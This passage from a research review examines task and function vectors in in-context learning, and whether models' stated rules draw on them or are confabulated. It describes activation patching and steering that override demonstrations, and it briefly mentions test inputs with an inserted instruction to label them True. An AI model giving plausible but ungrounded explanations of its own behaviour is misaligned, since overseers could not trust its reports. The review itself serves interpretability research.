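# Task vectors and function vectors in in-context learning, and whether a model's stated rule draws on them

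## Applying a rule, stating it, and three ways the two could be connected

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, called demonstrations, with no change to its weights (the numbers set by training). *In-context Learning* (Atkinson and Harsha, 2024) traces the modern study of it to Brown and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that GPT-3 could reach state-of-the-art results on many language benchmarks without further training.

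*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that much of what a model takes from the demonstrations fits into a single vector, a list of numbers that researchers can copy from one run of the model into another. With the vector in place, the model performs the task without the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues call theirs a task vector, Todd and colleagues call theirs a function vector, and the two groups compute them differently. A model can also state a rule when asked, but finding out whether its statement draws on the vector is harder than it looks.

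Take a prompt with four demonstrations and a query:

hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, full → empty, happy →

A capable model continues with "sad". If we replace the query with "What rule connects the first word of each pair to the second?", a good answer is that the second word is the opposite of the first. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, but completing the pair takes only one word and no mention of opposites, while answering the question requires describing the rule.

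In this report, articulation means stating the rule in words. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) tests it in a free-form version, where the model writes its own explanation, and a multiple-choice version, where it picks between two explanations. Only one of the two fits the data, as with "the input contains the word 'lizard'" and "the input starts with the word 'lizard'". Scoring a free-form rule takes some judgement. Many researchers check whether the description works when someone applies it to new cases, whereas *Beyond Prediction* (2026) compares it with each component of the intended concept, so a partly correct statement gets partial credit. Models can apply a rule well but articulate it badly, and the difference is called the articulation gap.

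### The antonym prompt inside a transformer

Language models of this kind are transformers, which first split the prompt into tokens, the units of text that the model processes. A token may be a word or part of one. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The short words and the arrows in the antonym prompt probably take one token each.

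The model turns each token into a vector (4,096 numbers long in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B) and refines it through a stack of layers. No layer starts from scratch. Each adds something to the vector that it received, and the running total at a given token position is the residual stream. Todd and colleagues write the step as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_{ℓj}

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, m_ℓ is the output of a small network (the multilayer perceptron) that works on one position at a time, and a_{ℓj} is the output of attention head j in that layer. Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. At the last arrow of the antonym prompt, a head can fetch information from "cold", "short", "late" and "empty" and write it into the arrow's residual stream. The heads that matter most for in-context tasks do roughly this: Todd and colleagues found that they attend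 mainly to the output words of the demonstrations. GPT-J, one of the models they used, has 28 layers of 16 heads, and they built its function vectors from just ten of those 448 heads.

Each position can read only from itself and earlier positions, so the state at "hot" contains nothing about "cold", while the state at the last arrow can draw on the whole prompt. At the top of the stack, the output layer converts the residual stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To produce text longer than one token, the model appends the token it has just produced and runs again, so "sad" takes one run and a sentence about opposites takes about as many runs as it has words.

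When someone asks for the rule after the demonstrations, the model generates its answer at positions that can attend to everything earlier in the prompt, including the demonstration words and any vector the model has built at the arrows. The architecture therefore allows the stated rule to draw on either source.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), however, reports that effective function vectors tend to appear only at the token just before an answer, which is a colon in its prompts and an arrow in this one. There may therefore be no such vector where the model begins to state the rule, and attention would have to retrieve it from an earlier token.

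### Patching and steering

Researchers learn what an internal state does by changing it and watching the output. One way to do this is patching, which replaces an activation (the vector at one layer and position) in one run with an activation from another run. For the antonym task, an experimenter runs the prompt above and saves the state at the last arrow in some middle layer. The experimenter then runs the model on "simple →" with no demonstrations, replaces the arrow's state with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers. If the model now predicts "complex", the saved state was enough to make it do the task. Hendel and colleagues did this for 18 tasks, including antonyms, and kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reach with demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor a saved state, accuracy was 10 to 20%.

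Patching can also run in the other direction, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different things. Putting a good state into a run that lacks it tests whether that state is sufficient for the behaviour, while putting a bad state into a successful run tests whether the good state it replaces is necessary. Suppose two heads each supply the antonym task to the last arrow, and either is enough. Restoring one rescues the behaviour, but corrupting one changes nothing, so an experimenter who only corrupted heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither head matters. A patch also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping states between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds the parts that track the person but misses the parts that track "the answer is a country". This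 is useful here because two prompts can share their format and input words and differ only in the rule.

Steering adds a vector v to the residual stream h without replacing its existing contents: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The right strength has to be found by search. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tried values from 0.5 to 5 and reported the best result across strengths and layers. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the text "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with a real word in place of x. Adding the antonym function vector raised the share of completions that contained an antonym from 2.4% to 52.7%, even though the sentence calls for a synonym. This experiment tested whether GPT-J would produce antonyms, but did not ask it to state the rule it was following.

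### Three accounts of where the stated rule comes from

On the shared-vector account, the model states the rule from the same vector it uses to perform the task. The model compresses the four pairs into a vector at the arrows, later layers use that vector to turn "happy" into "sad", and attention carries the same vector to the positions where the model answers the question about the rule. If this is right, changing the vector should change the stated rule even if the demonstrations stay the same. Damaging the vector should make the model worse at both applying the rule and stating it. If the vector encodes a slightly wrong version of the rule, the completions and the stated rule should be wrong in the same way.

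In the separate-inference account, the model works out the rule again from the demonstrations when it is asked to state the rule. Information from "hot → cold" and the other pairs reaches the statement without passing through the vector. The statement should then follow the demonstrations even if the vector is altered or removed, and the model could lose the ability to either apply or state the rule while keeping the other.

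On the plausible-guess account, the model's stated rule depends little on the vector or the details of the demonstrations. Lists of paired common words are often lists of opposites, so "opposites" is a good guess even with little evidence. If this account is right, models should tend to state familiar rules when the real rule is strange, and their statements should stay the same when the demonstrations are altered in a way that changes the rule but not the list's general appearance. People do something similar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 experiments, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) starts from the same concern about models, whose explanations are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind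 the decision.

Antonyms are a poor task for detecting a model that guesses its rule, because the guess would be right. A better task has a rule that the model couldn't guess from general expectations. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, give an example of this design, although they trained the preferences into the models' weights instead of putting them in the prompt. Their models learn to choose products such as washing machines for fictitious characters. The importance each character gives to price, noise and so on is a random number between −100 and 100, so a model can't work it out from common sense.

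Different accounts could hold for different rules. For example, a model might use the vector to state a familiar word-level rule but guess at a complicated labelling rule.

### What right and wrong statements leave open

If the model's output states that each pair consists of opposites, it correctly describes the demonstrations, but a reader could infer the same rule without access to the model's internals. The shared-vector account and the separate-inference account both predict a correct statement, so observing one doesn't help distinguish between them.

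In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) show that a model can seem to have access to its internal states when it could be answering from the text alone. They revisited an experiment in which a model learned in context to predict labels computed from its own hidden states. Simple classifiers trained only on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat the model. When they scrambled the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell nearly to the level of always guessing the most common label. The problem is worse for the antonym prompt, because its text contains the rule by construction.

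Atkinson and colleagues call a report faithful if it matches the behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process that produces the behaviour. A system could be faithful without being grounded, and they call such a case a "correct confabulator".

Correlations between the two abilities are also weak evidence that they share a mechanism. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which tests rule induction with text games, finds that models that are better at verbalizing rules also tend to play more efficiently (a rank correlation of 0.54 over 48 combinations of model and task; for humans it is 0.85). But a generally stronger model would be better at both even if the two skills shared no mechanism.

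A wrong statement of the rule is not decisive either. If a model completes antonyms perfectly and then misdescribes the rule, the description could still draw on the vector used to complete them, because that vector may not contain enough information to support an accurate description. Todd and colleagues stress that a function vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, rather than performing the task itself, and a vector could trigger a procedure without specifying what it does.

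Alternatively, the vector may contain the information, but the model may fail to put it into words. Nadaf passed function vectors through the model's own output layer and got incoherent lists of tokens, even for vectors that steered the model with over 90% accuracy. Such a vector is in a form the model can use to perform the task, but perhaps not to describe it. The layer where the vector appears could matter too. Atkinson and colleagues found that in models that chose well but reported badly, the trained weights mattered most for choosing at layer 49 and for reporting at layer 38. They speculate that preferences must appear early enough in the network for its existing verbalization mechanisms to use them. A shared vector could likewise appear too late for the model to state the rule.

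### Making the vector and the demonstrations disagree

When the vector and the demonstrations carry the same rule, the shared-vector and separate-inference accounts mostly predict that the model will state the same thing. Pairing a vector for one rule with demonstrations of another would distinguish the two accounts.

One test keeps the four antonym pairs in the prompt but changes the vector. The experimenter extracts a synonym vector from other prompts, with pairs like "big → large" and "quick → fast", and substitutes it for the antonym vector as the model processes the antonym prompt. After confirming that the model now completes "happy →" with "glad", the experimenter asks it for the rule. If the model answers "synonyms", that answer must have come through the vector, because no reading of "hot → cold" would support it. If the model answers "opposites" while its completions are synonyms,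 the stated rule comes from another source.

Hendel and colleagues have done half of this experiment. They gave models demonstrations of one task and patched in the task vector of another. When the demonstrations called for the last item of a list and the vector was for the first item, the model returned the first item 78% of the time. When the demonstrations turned present tense into past and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model returned the "-ing" form 95% of the time. So a vector can override demonstrations that are still in the prompt, but they scored only the model's completions, not a stated rule.

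In the second half, the question has to come before any completion. If the model has already printed "glad", the prompt contains a synonym pair, and the model could infer the new rule from its own output. It is also cleaner to swap the vector at the arrows, where it ordinarily forms, and see whether later positions use it, than to add the synonym vector where the statement begins. Task vectors sometimes have words that describe the task among their top tokens. Hendel and colleagues found "English" among those for a French-to-English vector, and in some cases "translate". If "synonym" is among the top tokens of the synonym vector, adding the vector where the statement begins could push that word straight into the answer. This would show that the vector can drive a statement, but not whether it normally does. The swap should cover every arrow, since one untouched antonym vector could be enough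 to supply the old rule.

An answer of "synonyms" after a swap at the arrows is therefore stronger evidence than "opposites", because it is hard to explain without the vector. "Opposites" counts against the shared-vector account only if the swap replaced every copy of the vector that the statement could have used. It also doesn't show whether the model inferred the rule afresh from the demonstrations or guessed it. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to change the demonstrations to an unfamiliar rule and check whether the stated rule changes to match.

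Disabling the heads that carry the vector is a cruder test. The experimenter replaces their outputs with zeros or an average value, then measures completion and articulation. The shared-vector account predicts that both will drop, while the separate-inference account allows articulation to survive. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) runs the completion part of this test. Because function-vector heads also score fairly high as induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, the experiment spares any that rank in the top 2% for induction. If the test were extended to articulation, a drop in both abilities might mean only that the heads do several jobs or that the damage was general. Survival would also be ambiguous, because networks can compensate for disabled heads. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over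 when others fail and make up around 70% of the loss in one study.

One can also compare the model's mistakes in applying a rule with its mistakes in stating it, which requires no intervention. Suppose the model completes "happy →" with "unhappy" and "hot →" with "not hot", and states the rule as "negate the first word". This statement correctly describes what the model does, even though it is wrong about the demonstrations. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* counts such a statement as correct if it describes the model's behaviour over a wide range of inputs. Matching errors favour a common source for the completions and the stated rule, but two separate inferences from the same misleading examples could easily reach the same wrong rule.

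A second model's explanations can serve as a control. If they predict the first model's behaviour as well as the first model's own explanations do, the match reflects what is plausible to models in general. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) made this comparison and found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better in every model family tested. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding by Song and colleagues that models predict their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predict that of other models. Even a clear advantage would show only that some internal information reaches the explanation, not that this information comes from the task vector.

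### Contained, extractable, used

Claims about what a vector "represents" conflate three things that need different evidence. The vector may contain information about the rule, meaning that it varies with the rule. Some decoder may be able to extract that information. And the model may use the information when it states the rule. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. Its example of the difference between the first two is the retina, whose signals contain a seen object's identity in a format that needs much more processing before a simple decoder can extract it. It adds that a system can hold relevant, easily decoded information without using it.

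Extraction is the claim most likely to be mistaken for a stronger one, because a decoder that produces the word "opposites" looks like the model explaining itself. The decoder may instead be inferring the rule on its own. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods that use a language model to answer questions about another model's internal states. On six sets of factual questions, with Llama 3, the better method averaged 64%, the same as a model given only the original text and no internal states. They also showed that the states hold enough of the input for a trained model to reconstruct it, and that answering from the reconstruction worked about as well for most of the question sets. A decoder given the state at the last arrow could similarly recover something like "hot → cold" and infer the rule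 from that.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding defines the use of information relative to a particular task. The definition divides a system at some internal state into an upstream part that produces the state and a downstream part that acts on it. Completing "happy →" and answering a question about the rule are different tasks in this sense, and the layers and positions downstream of the arrow may not treat its state the same way in both. The interventions by Hendel and colleagues and by Todd and colleagues show that models use task and function vectors to complete pairs. Testing whether models also use them to state the rule requires intervening on the vectors again and scoring the model's answer.

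## Models that label correctly but state the wrong rule

Researchers can measure the articulation gap from a model's outputs alone. They choose a rule, show the model demonstrations of it, score its labels on new inputs, and separately ask it to state the rule. *Instruction Induction* (2022) made the same distinction. It asks models for a single instruction that would turn every demonstrated input into its output, whereas earlier work had mostly asked them to carry out the task on a held-out example.

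A low score for the stated rule can have ordinary causes. The demonstrations may fit several rules, the grader may reject a good paraphrase, or writing a rule may be harder than writing a label. The experiments differ a lot in how well they exclude these causes.

### Simple rules about short texts

An early systematic test is ArticulateRules, a dataset that Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans built for *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*. Each input is a string of about five words or digits, labeled True or False according to a rule such as "contains the word W" or "repeats the word W and contains a digit". The rules come from 29 templates, which the researchers call rule functions.

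Ordinary examples don't fully determine a rule like this. If every True input contains "dog" in lower case, it is unclear whether "DOG" should count. The researchers therefore altered inputs in 15 ways, for example by changing the case, misspelling a word, translating it, or inserting an instruction to label the input True. Half of the 64 demonstrations in each prompt used altered inputs.

They then took the three rules that each model labelled best. GPT-3 labelled 99% of ordinary inputs and 90% of altered ones correctly, but only 7% of its free-form statements were right. For Curie, a smaller model, the figure was 1%, and for GPT-4 it was 72%. (The best three rules can differ from model to model, so these percentages don't necessarily describe the same rules.)

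The multiple-choice version removes much of the difficulty of composing a rule, because the model only has to choose between two explanations, and a guess is as likely to be right as it is for a label. GPT-4 chose correctly every time, while GPT-3 did so 45% of the time, close to chance. So the difficulty of writing a rule can't fully explain GPT-3's failure, although it was a base model not trained to follow instructions and may have handled the question format badly.

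GPT-3 labelled inputs too poorly on most of the 29 rules to make asking for the rule worthwhile. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it (continued its training) on labelled examples. It then labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered inputs correctly on ten rules, but stated none of the ten correctly in 200 attempts. Next they trained it on correct explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. Its accuracy at stating the rule stayed at zero for seven rules and reached 40% for "contains the words W and W′ in sorted order", 15% for a word plus a digit, and 5% for the simplest rule, that the input contains a given word.

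Many of its wrong answers contained the right word. When the rule was "does not contain the word 'suffix'", it wrote that the input contains "suffix" and a word starting with "s". Negation also caused errors in multiple choice. Before any training on explanations, the fine-tuned model picked the correct option 8% of the time for "does not start with the word W" and 16.5% for "does not contain the word W". Random guessing would get about half right, so something was making the model choose the wrong option. One possible cause is resemblance between the option and the inputs, which Sherburn and colleagues mention as a way to do well on multiple choice without articulating anything.

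The researchers also offer a hypothesis about the ten zeros, which they did not test. Fine-tuning may have only added a linear classifier, a weighted sum of the model's final activations that yields True or False. The model would have no way to describe a step added at the end of its processing. If so, the zeros are weak evidence about in-context learning, which adds no such step. However, the prompts still contained 32 demonstrations, and the researchers found that 16 were enough for a person to work out even the most complex rule. The fine-tuned model was therefore also failing to infer the rule from the prompt.

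The same caution applies to *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a forum post whose author trained models to sort numbers and to look up colours in tables. The lookup requires a subtraction that the instructions never mention, so the model has to learn it in training. A model that can't state a rule stored in its weights might still be able to state one it has just learned from a prompt.

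Grading errors probably don't explain the low scores. GPT-4 graded the fine-tuned models and agreed with human judgements about 95% of the time. The researchers also checked 200 of the in-context statements by hand for rules that differed from the intended one but still described the model's labels, and found none. Every statement either gave the intended rule or contradicted the demonstrations.

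### When only one rule fits the demonstrations

*Beyond Prediction*, by Liu, Wan and Liu, deals with ambiguity more strictly. Its items have seven or eight attributes (x1, x2 and so on), each low, medium or high, and a hidden rule determines whether an action HELPS or HURTS an item. Each rule has K conditions, where K is 3 or 4, and the other four attributes never matter. An AND rule requires all K conditions to hold, an OR rule at least one, and an m-of-K rule at least m. For example, under one AND rule, the action HELPS an item if x1, x2 and x4 are each low or medium.

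The researchers made 48 such rules and gave the models 100 or 200 demonstrations of each. They then listed every rule of the same form and checked which ones fitted. With 100 demonstrations, only the true rule survived in 47 of the 48 cases, and with 200 it was the only survivor in all of them. They also derived a general bound on the chance that some rival rule survives:

P(a rival survives) ≤ (N − 1)(1 − δ)^H

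Here N is the number of rules that behave differently from one another, and H is the number of demonstrations. δ is the smallest of the rivals' rates of disagreement with the true rule, each averaged over HELPS and HURTS cases. Each demonstration can rule out a rival, so the chance that a rival remains shrinks geometrically as H grows. In practice, the median number of demonstrations needed was between 14 and 52, well below the number the models received.

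The rule is unique only within the class of rules that the researchers listed. The prompt gives the form of the rule, such as AND, but not the fact that each condition is a threshold. This omission is unlikely to matter much with this many demonstrations.

The models tested were Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. All four date from 2024 or early 2025, so the gap may be a different size in current models. Each range below runs from the lowest-scoring model to the highest, and guessing would give 50% in the three labelling columns.

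| Form of rule | Labelling directly | Labelling by the model's stated rule | Labelling by the true rule, when supplied | Stated rule fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 72–83% | 52–63% | 80–99% | 0–6% |
| OR | 69–80% | 50–51% | 64–97% | 0% |
| m-of-K | 67–73% | 51–53% | 68–83% | 0% |

A paired comparison on the same queries shows the same pattern. Among queries that a model had labelled correctly, its stated rule gave the wrong label for 32 to 39%. Cases where the rule was right and the model was wrong were much rarer. For Qwen, only the model's label was correct on 84 queries, and only the rule's label was correct on 18.

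The stated rules consistently included too many attributes. The prompt asked for only the attributes that matter, of which there are at most four, but the models listed between 6.6 and 7.5 on average, and none ever listed exactly the right set. (Qwen's 6% for AND is still possible because an attribute with all three levels allowed adds no condition.) When a model named a relevant attribute but got its levels wrong, it mostly allowed too many, and for three of the four models, every wrong value of m was too high. Extra attributes ruin an OR rule, because when almost any item meets at least one listed condition, the rule labels nearly everything HELPS and scores 50%.

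An accuracy of 75% doesn't show that a model has the whole rule. Suppose that the queries for the AND rule above are half HELPS and half HURTS, drawn evenly from the possible items. Checking x1 alone would label about 74% of them correctly, and checking x1 and x2 would label about 89% correctly. A model could therefore match the accuracies in the table with only part of the rule, and it would be unfair to expect it to state the whole rule. But a statement of the x1 condition alone would also score about 74%, while the models' stated AND rules scored 52 to 63%. So even if the labels come from part of the rule, the statements don't describe that part.

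Some models had trouble applying a rule even when they were given it. Given the true OR rule in the compact format of the prompt, Mistral labelled 64% of queries correctly, fewer than it did from the demonstrations alone. With room to reason, it reached 100%. This difficulty can't explain the poor results in the last column of the table, because the researchers checked the content of each stated rule against the true one over the possible inputs, up to a limit of 4,096. Two rules counted as the same whenever they gave the same labels, so the researchers didn't have to grade paraphrases.

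The gaps were similar on two older machine-learning datasets. On one, which is used for classifying mushrooms, Qwen labelled 96% of queries correctly from the demonstrations and 67% using its own stated rule.

### Supplying parts of the rule, and training models to state it

When models were told which attributes matter, between 19% (Gemma) and 84% (Llama) of their statements of AND rules became fully correct. Recovery stayed at zero for OR and m-of-K rules, which suggests that not knowing the relevant attributes is only part of the problem. Supplying only the allowed levels had almost no effect for any form of rule.

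Supplying both the attributes and their levels raised recovery to between 81% and 100% for AND and OR rules. This is a modest result, because a model that knows the rule's form only has to copy out the attributes and levels to state the rule. For m-of-K rules, which also need a threshold that was not supplied, recovery ranged from 0% for Gemma to 100% for Mistral.

In the more revealing decoy experiment, the researchers supplied the correct attributes but added one wrong level to each condition, so the hint contradicted the demonstrations. Recovery fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and rule form, and the twelfth was already at zero. For OR rules, it fell to between 0 and 38%. A model that checked the hint against its 100 or 200 demonstrations would have found the mistake. These models mostly didn't find it, although the prompt gave them reason to rely on the hint by presenting it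 as information about the rule.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or for a critique and a revision, didn't reliably improve the stated rules. Training did. The researchers took Qwen2.5-7B, a tenth the size of the largest model in the main test, and trained it on 3,000 m-of-K rules:

| Training | Labelling accuracy | Stated rule fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| Stating rules only | 50% | 96% |
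| Stating rules and labelling | 98% | 97% |

The skill carried over to AND and OR rules, which were not in the training. The demonstrations therefore contain enough information for even a small model to state the rule, so being too small doesn't explain why the larger models fail to state it.

The middle row is the most interesting for whether labels and stated rules share a source. The model states 96% of the rules correctly but labels at chance. It may have two separate abilities, as the separate-inference account allows, or, more mundanely, its training may have damaged its ability to answer HELP or HURT at all, since only lists of attributes and levels were rewarded. Similarly, the fine-tuned GPT-3 had seen thousands of demonstrations ending in one-word labels before it was asked for a sentence, which may have damaged its ability to state a rule. The joint training doesn't settle the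 question either, because it might have connected the stated rule to whatever drives the labels or taught the model two separate procedures.

### Why a correct answer can come before a correct rule

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks where a lucky guess is much less likely. Its rules transform lists of numbers. For example, one rule turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. After five examples, the model either states the rule or transforms a new list. With lists of three numbers, GPT-4o transformed 68% correctly and stated 41% of the rules correctly, while Claude 3.5 transformed 79% and stated 44%. But with lists of eight numbers, GPT-4 did slightly better at stating the rule (46%) than at applying it (42%).

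Li and colleagues tested whether applying the rule was easier than stating it by changing one of three examples so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50% to 13% for stating and from 66% to 15% for applying. They take the similar drops to mean that the tasks are about equally hard, but two tasks can depend equally on their inputs and still differ in difficulty. It seems safer to conclude that neither score came from guessing, because one bad example should make little difference to a guess. This counts against the plausible-guess account in its purest form.

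Some of the gap also reflects the model's unfamiliarity with the request. When the prompt included five solved problems, GPT-4o's accuracy at stating rules for number lists rose from 46% to 63%, while its accuracy at transforming the lists stayed at 76%, so the gap shrank by more than half. For strings of letters, including solved problems did not change the gap.

Another argument in *MIRAGE* is weaker. *MIRAGE* added examples one at a time and recorded when each model first stated the rule and when it first answered a fixed query correctly. The correct answer usually came first, and *MIRAGE* argues that a model working from a rule should have the rule by the time it can apply it. But the examples can settle the answer to a query while several rules still fit them. Suppose the remaining rules differ only in whether x4 must be low or can also be medium. They all give an item with low x4 the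 same label. *Beyond Prediction* counted how often this happens with its own rules and found that 82% of the queries had a settled label before the demonstrations had singled out the rule. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore often answer correctly before it could name the rule. This does not explain why models still label better than they state the rule after 100 or 200 demonstrations, when the rule is settled too.

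What might a model be doing if it isn't applying a rule? Li and colleagues propose that it leans on examples close to the query. They measure the distance between an example x and a query t by the position where the two differ most:

d(x, t) = max_k |x_k − t_k|

Given five randomly drawn examples of five-number lists, GPT-4o got 66% of answers right. Its accuracy rose to 84% when every example was within a distance of 1 from the query, and fell to 49% when every example differed from the query by more than 1 in every position. Someone who knows that [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7] can make a good guess about [3, 4, 7] without formulating the rule, and a model that works this way may have no general rule to report. But nearby examples don't seem to explain all of GPT-4o's accuracy, since it still got 49% right without them.

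Stating a rule also requires a model to judge how much to commit to, whereas labelling only requires it to pick a label. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs play the game of science*, had 12 models deduce hidden rules in a card game and rated the models on a scale from overcautious to reckless. Models with the same evidence could differ in what they state because they differ in how readily they commit.

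### Results from 2026

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY*. In half of the tasks, a guardian's class and role determine which weapon defeats it, and in the others they determine which extra steps the player must take. Demonstrations contain enough information to recover the rule. The score for play is the success rate multiplied by an efficiency term,

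(n/t − 1)/(n − 1)

where n is the number of attempts that exhaustive trial and error would need and t is the number that the player used. Success on the first attempt earns 1 and success on the last earns 0. With five attempts available, needing a second one already cuts the score to 0.38. Another model graded the stated rules, and it agreed with two human graders about as closely as they agreed with each other.

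The correlation between stating a rule and playing by it was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for humans. For models, it was 0.72 on weapon rules but 0.36 on extra-step rules, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few data points. Either score could be much higher than the other. Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.60 for playing and zero for stating on weapon rules with an exception, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.03 for playing and 0.42 for stating on one kind of step rule. Playing takes several correct moves in a row, so a model can infer the rule and still fail. GPT-5.4-mini did considerably better on step rules when it could give its answer in one turn.

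Copying explains some of the models' play when they aren't using a rule. In one weapon task, two models did best when the demonstrations did not yet determine the rule, and got worse as more were added. Their scores followed the success rate of a player who picks at random among the weapons seen so far, which fell as the demonstrations added more weapons to pick from.

The human figure deserves some caution because it comes from seven people who each attempted one version of a task type. The models also had a limit of 512 tokens per response, which may have cut short their reasoning. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares the rules that models and people give for visual puzzles, but its human data include rules only for puzzles that people had solved. These data therefore can't independently measure how often people solve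 a puzzle and how often they can explain it.

Stronger models can state much harder rules than these. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, where contestants work out parts of an unfamiliar language from a small set of examples. Members of the olympiad's jury graded the answers and explanations together, without knowing which model had written them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, which would have won a gold medal and fourth place. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

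An automatic scorer that ignored explanations gave the two models 75.1 and 56.4, so having to explain their answers did not lower their scores. A combination of mid-size open models did worse with the jury, scoring 20.3 compared with 33.5 on the automatic score. This comparison is only a rough measure of the articulation gap, because the jury weighted the problems differently and the automatic scorer gave credit for partly correct words. The models do not appear to have simply recited grammars from their training data, since removing the language names and background information lowered Opus's automatic score by 3 points, well within the margin of error.

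According to the jury's comments, Gemini contradicted itself on a problem about colour terms in Yélî Dnye. In the earlier assignments, it wrongly explained that nouns for objects come from colour terms by reduplication, the repetition of all or part of a word. When a later assignment asked outright how the colour terms are formed, Gemini correctly explained that some come from reduplication and others from comparison. Sánchez and colleagues had requested a separate explanation for every assignment, which made contradictions more likely, but the case still shows that it is risky to conclude from one prompt that a model can't state a rule.

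The jury also found some explanations more complicated than those of human contestants. In a problem on Komnzo verbs, Gemini divided two verb forms in the wrong place, then invented a sound change to make its analysis fit. This resembles the padded rules of the older open models, although Gemini scored far higher.

The frontier models in these results are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If a model writes the rule down while reasoning, it can read its own text when it produces both the answer and the explanation, so the two can agree without a shared internal vector. The same problem affects an experiment with GPT-4 that The Debrief describes. GPT-4 stated a rule before it labelled new objects, and for rules in simple propositional logic its labels matched the statement 96.3% of the time. The Debrief calls this a strong sign of a common underlying representation,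 but GPT-4 would produce the same agreement by following the rule it had just written.

### Why behaviour can't choose among the three accounts

A model that labels correctly but states the wrong rule fits all three accounts. It could draw on the vector it uses for labeling and still misstate the rule, it could infer the rule a second time from the demonstrations and get it wrong, or it could guess wrong. Any of these could produce a stated rule that lists nearly every attribute.

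A simple version of the shared-vector account, in which the stated rule fully and accurately describes whatever drives the labels, doesn't fit models whose stated rules spoil a third of their correct labels. Pure guessing doesn't fit the results with corrupted examples in *MIRAGE*, at least for statements that were correct to begin with, but the wrong statements could still be guesses. One way to test this would be to shuffle the labels in the demonstrations and see whether the over-long lists of attributes change.

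That would help detect guessing, but it couldn't separate the other two accounts, because changing the demonstrations also changes any vector the model builds from them. Sherburn and colleagues met a similar limit with ArticulateRules, where a model could get even a perfect score either by introspecting or by predicting a likely continuation of the text. They suggested looking inside the model to see whether labelling and articulation depend on the same features.

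## Extracting a demonstrated task as a vector

In October 2023, two groups posted preprints on extracting a demonstrated task from a model's activations as a vector. Hendel and colleagues copied a whole residual-stream state from a prompt with demonstrations, while Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of a few attention heads. The two methods support slightly different conclusions.

### A dummy query and a copied state

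Hendel and colleagues start from a picture in learning theory. A learning algorithm reads some examples and settles on a function, which then handles new inputs without going back to the examples. If in-context learning works this way, the model's computation splits in two:

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

Here T is the transformer, S is the demonstrations and x is the query. A compresses S into a task vector θ, and f applies θ to x. The researchers propose that the early layers compute θ at the last arrow in the prompt and the later layers apply it.

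An ordinary run doesn't keep these two parts separate. The early layers at the last arrow can read the query, so the state there may depend on "happy" as well as on the demonstrations. The later layers can still read the demonstrations, so they may not need the state.

The researchers solve the first problem by ending the original prompt with an unrelated dummy query (such as "plum") and an arrow. They save the state at that arrow after layer L as θ, then patch it in at the same layer when the model runs on the real query. The patching solves the second problem, because the new prompt contains only the real query and an arrow.

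The saved state can't contain the answer, because it comes from a prompt that never included the real query. The later layers have to get the query from its own position and combine it with θ. Hendel and colleagues tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy query, but that method performed poorly.

They ran the procedure on seven models: three sizes of LLaMA, three of Pythia, and GPT-J. The 18 tasks covered letters and lists, translation, grammar, and facts, and every answer was a single token. They chose the layer L by testing each layer on separate development data, and accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer in every model.

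The 80 to 90% of ordinary accuracy that the vectors preserved is an average over tasks, and single tasks vary a lot:

| Task and model | No demonstrations | Task vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense, LLaMA 13B | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms, LLaMA 13B | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| French to English, LLaMA 13B | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter, LLaMA 13B | 5% | 34% | 50% |
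| English to Spanish, Pythia 2.8B | 10% | 26% | 76% |
| Next letter, Pythia 12B | 15% | 96% | 76% |

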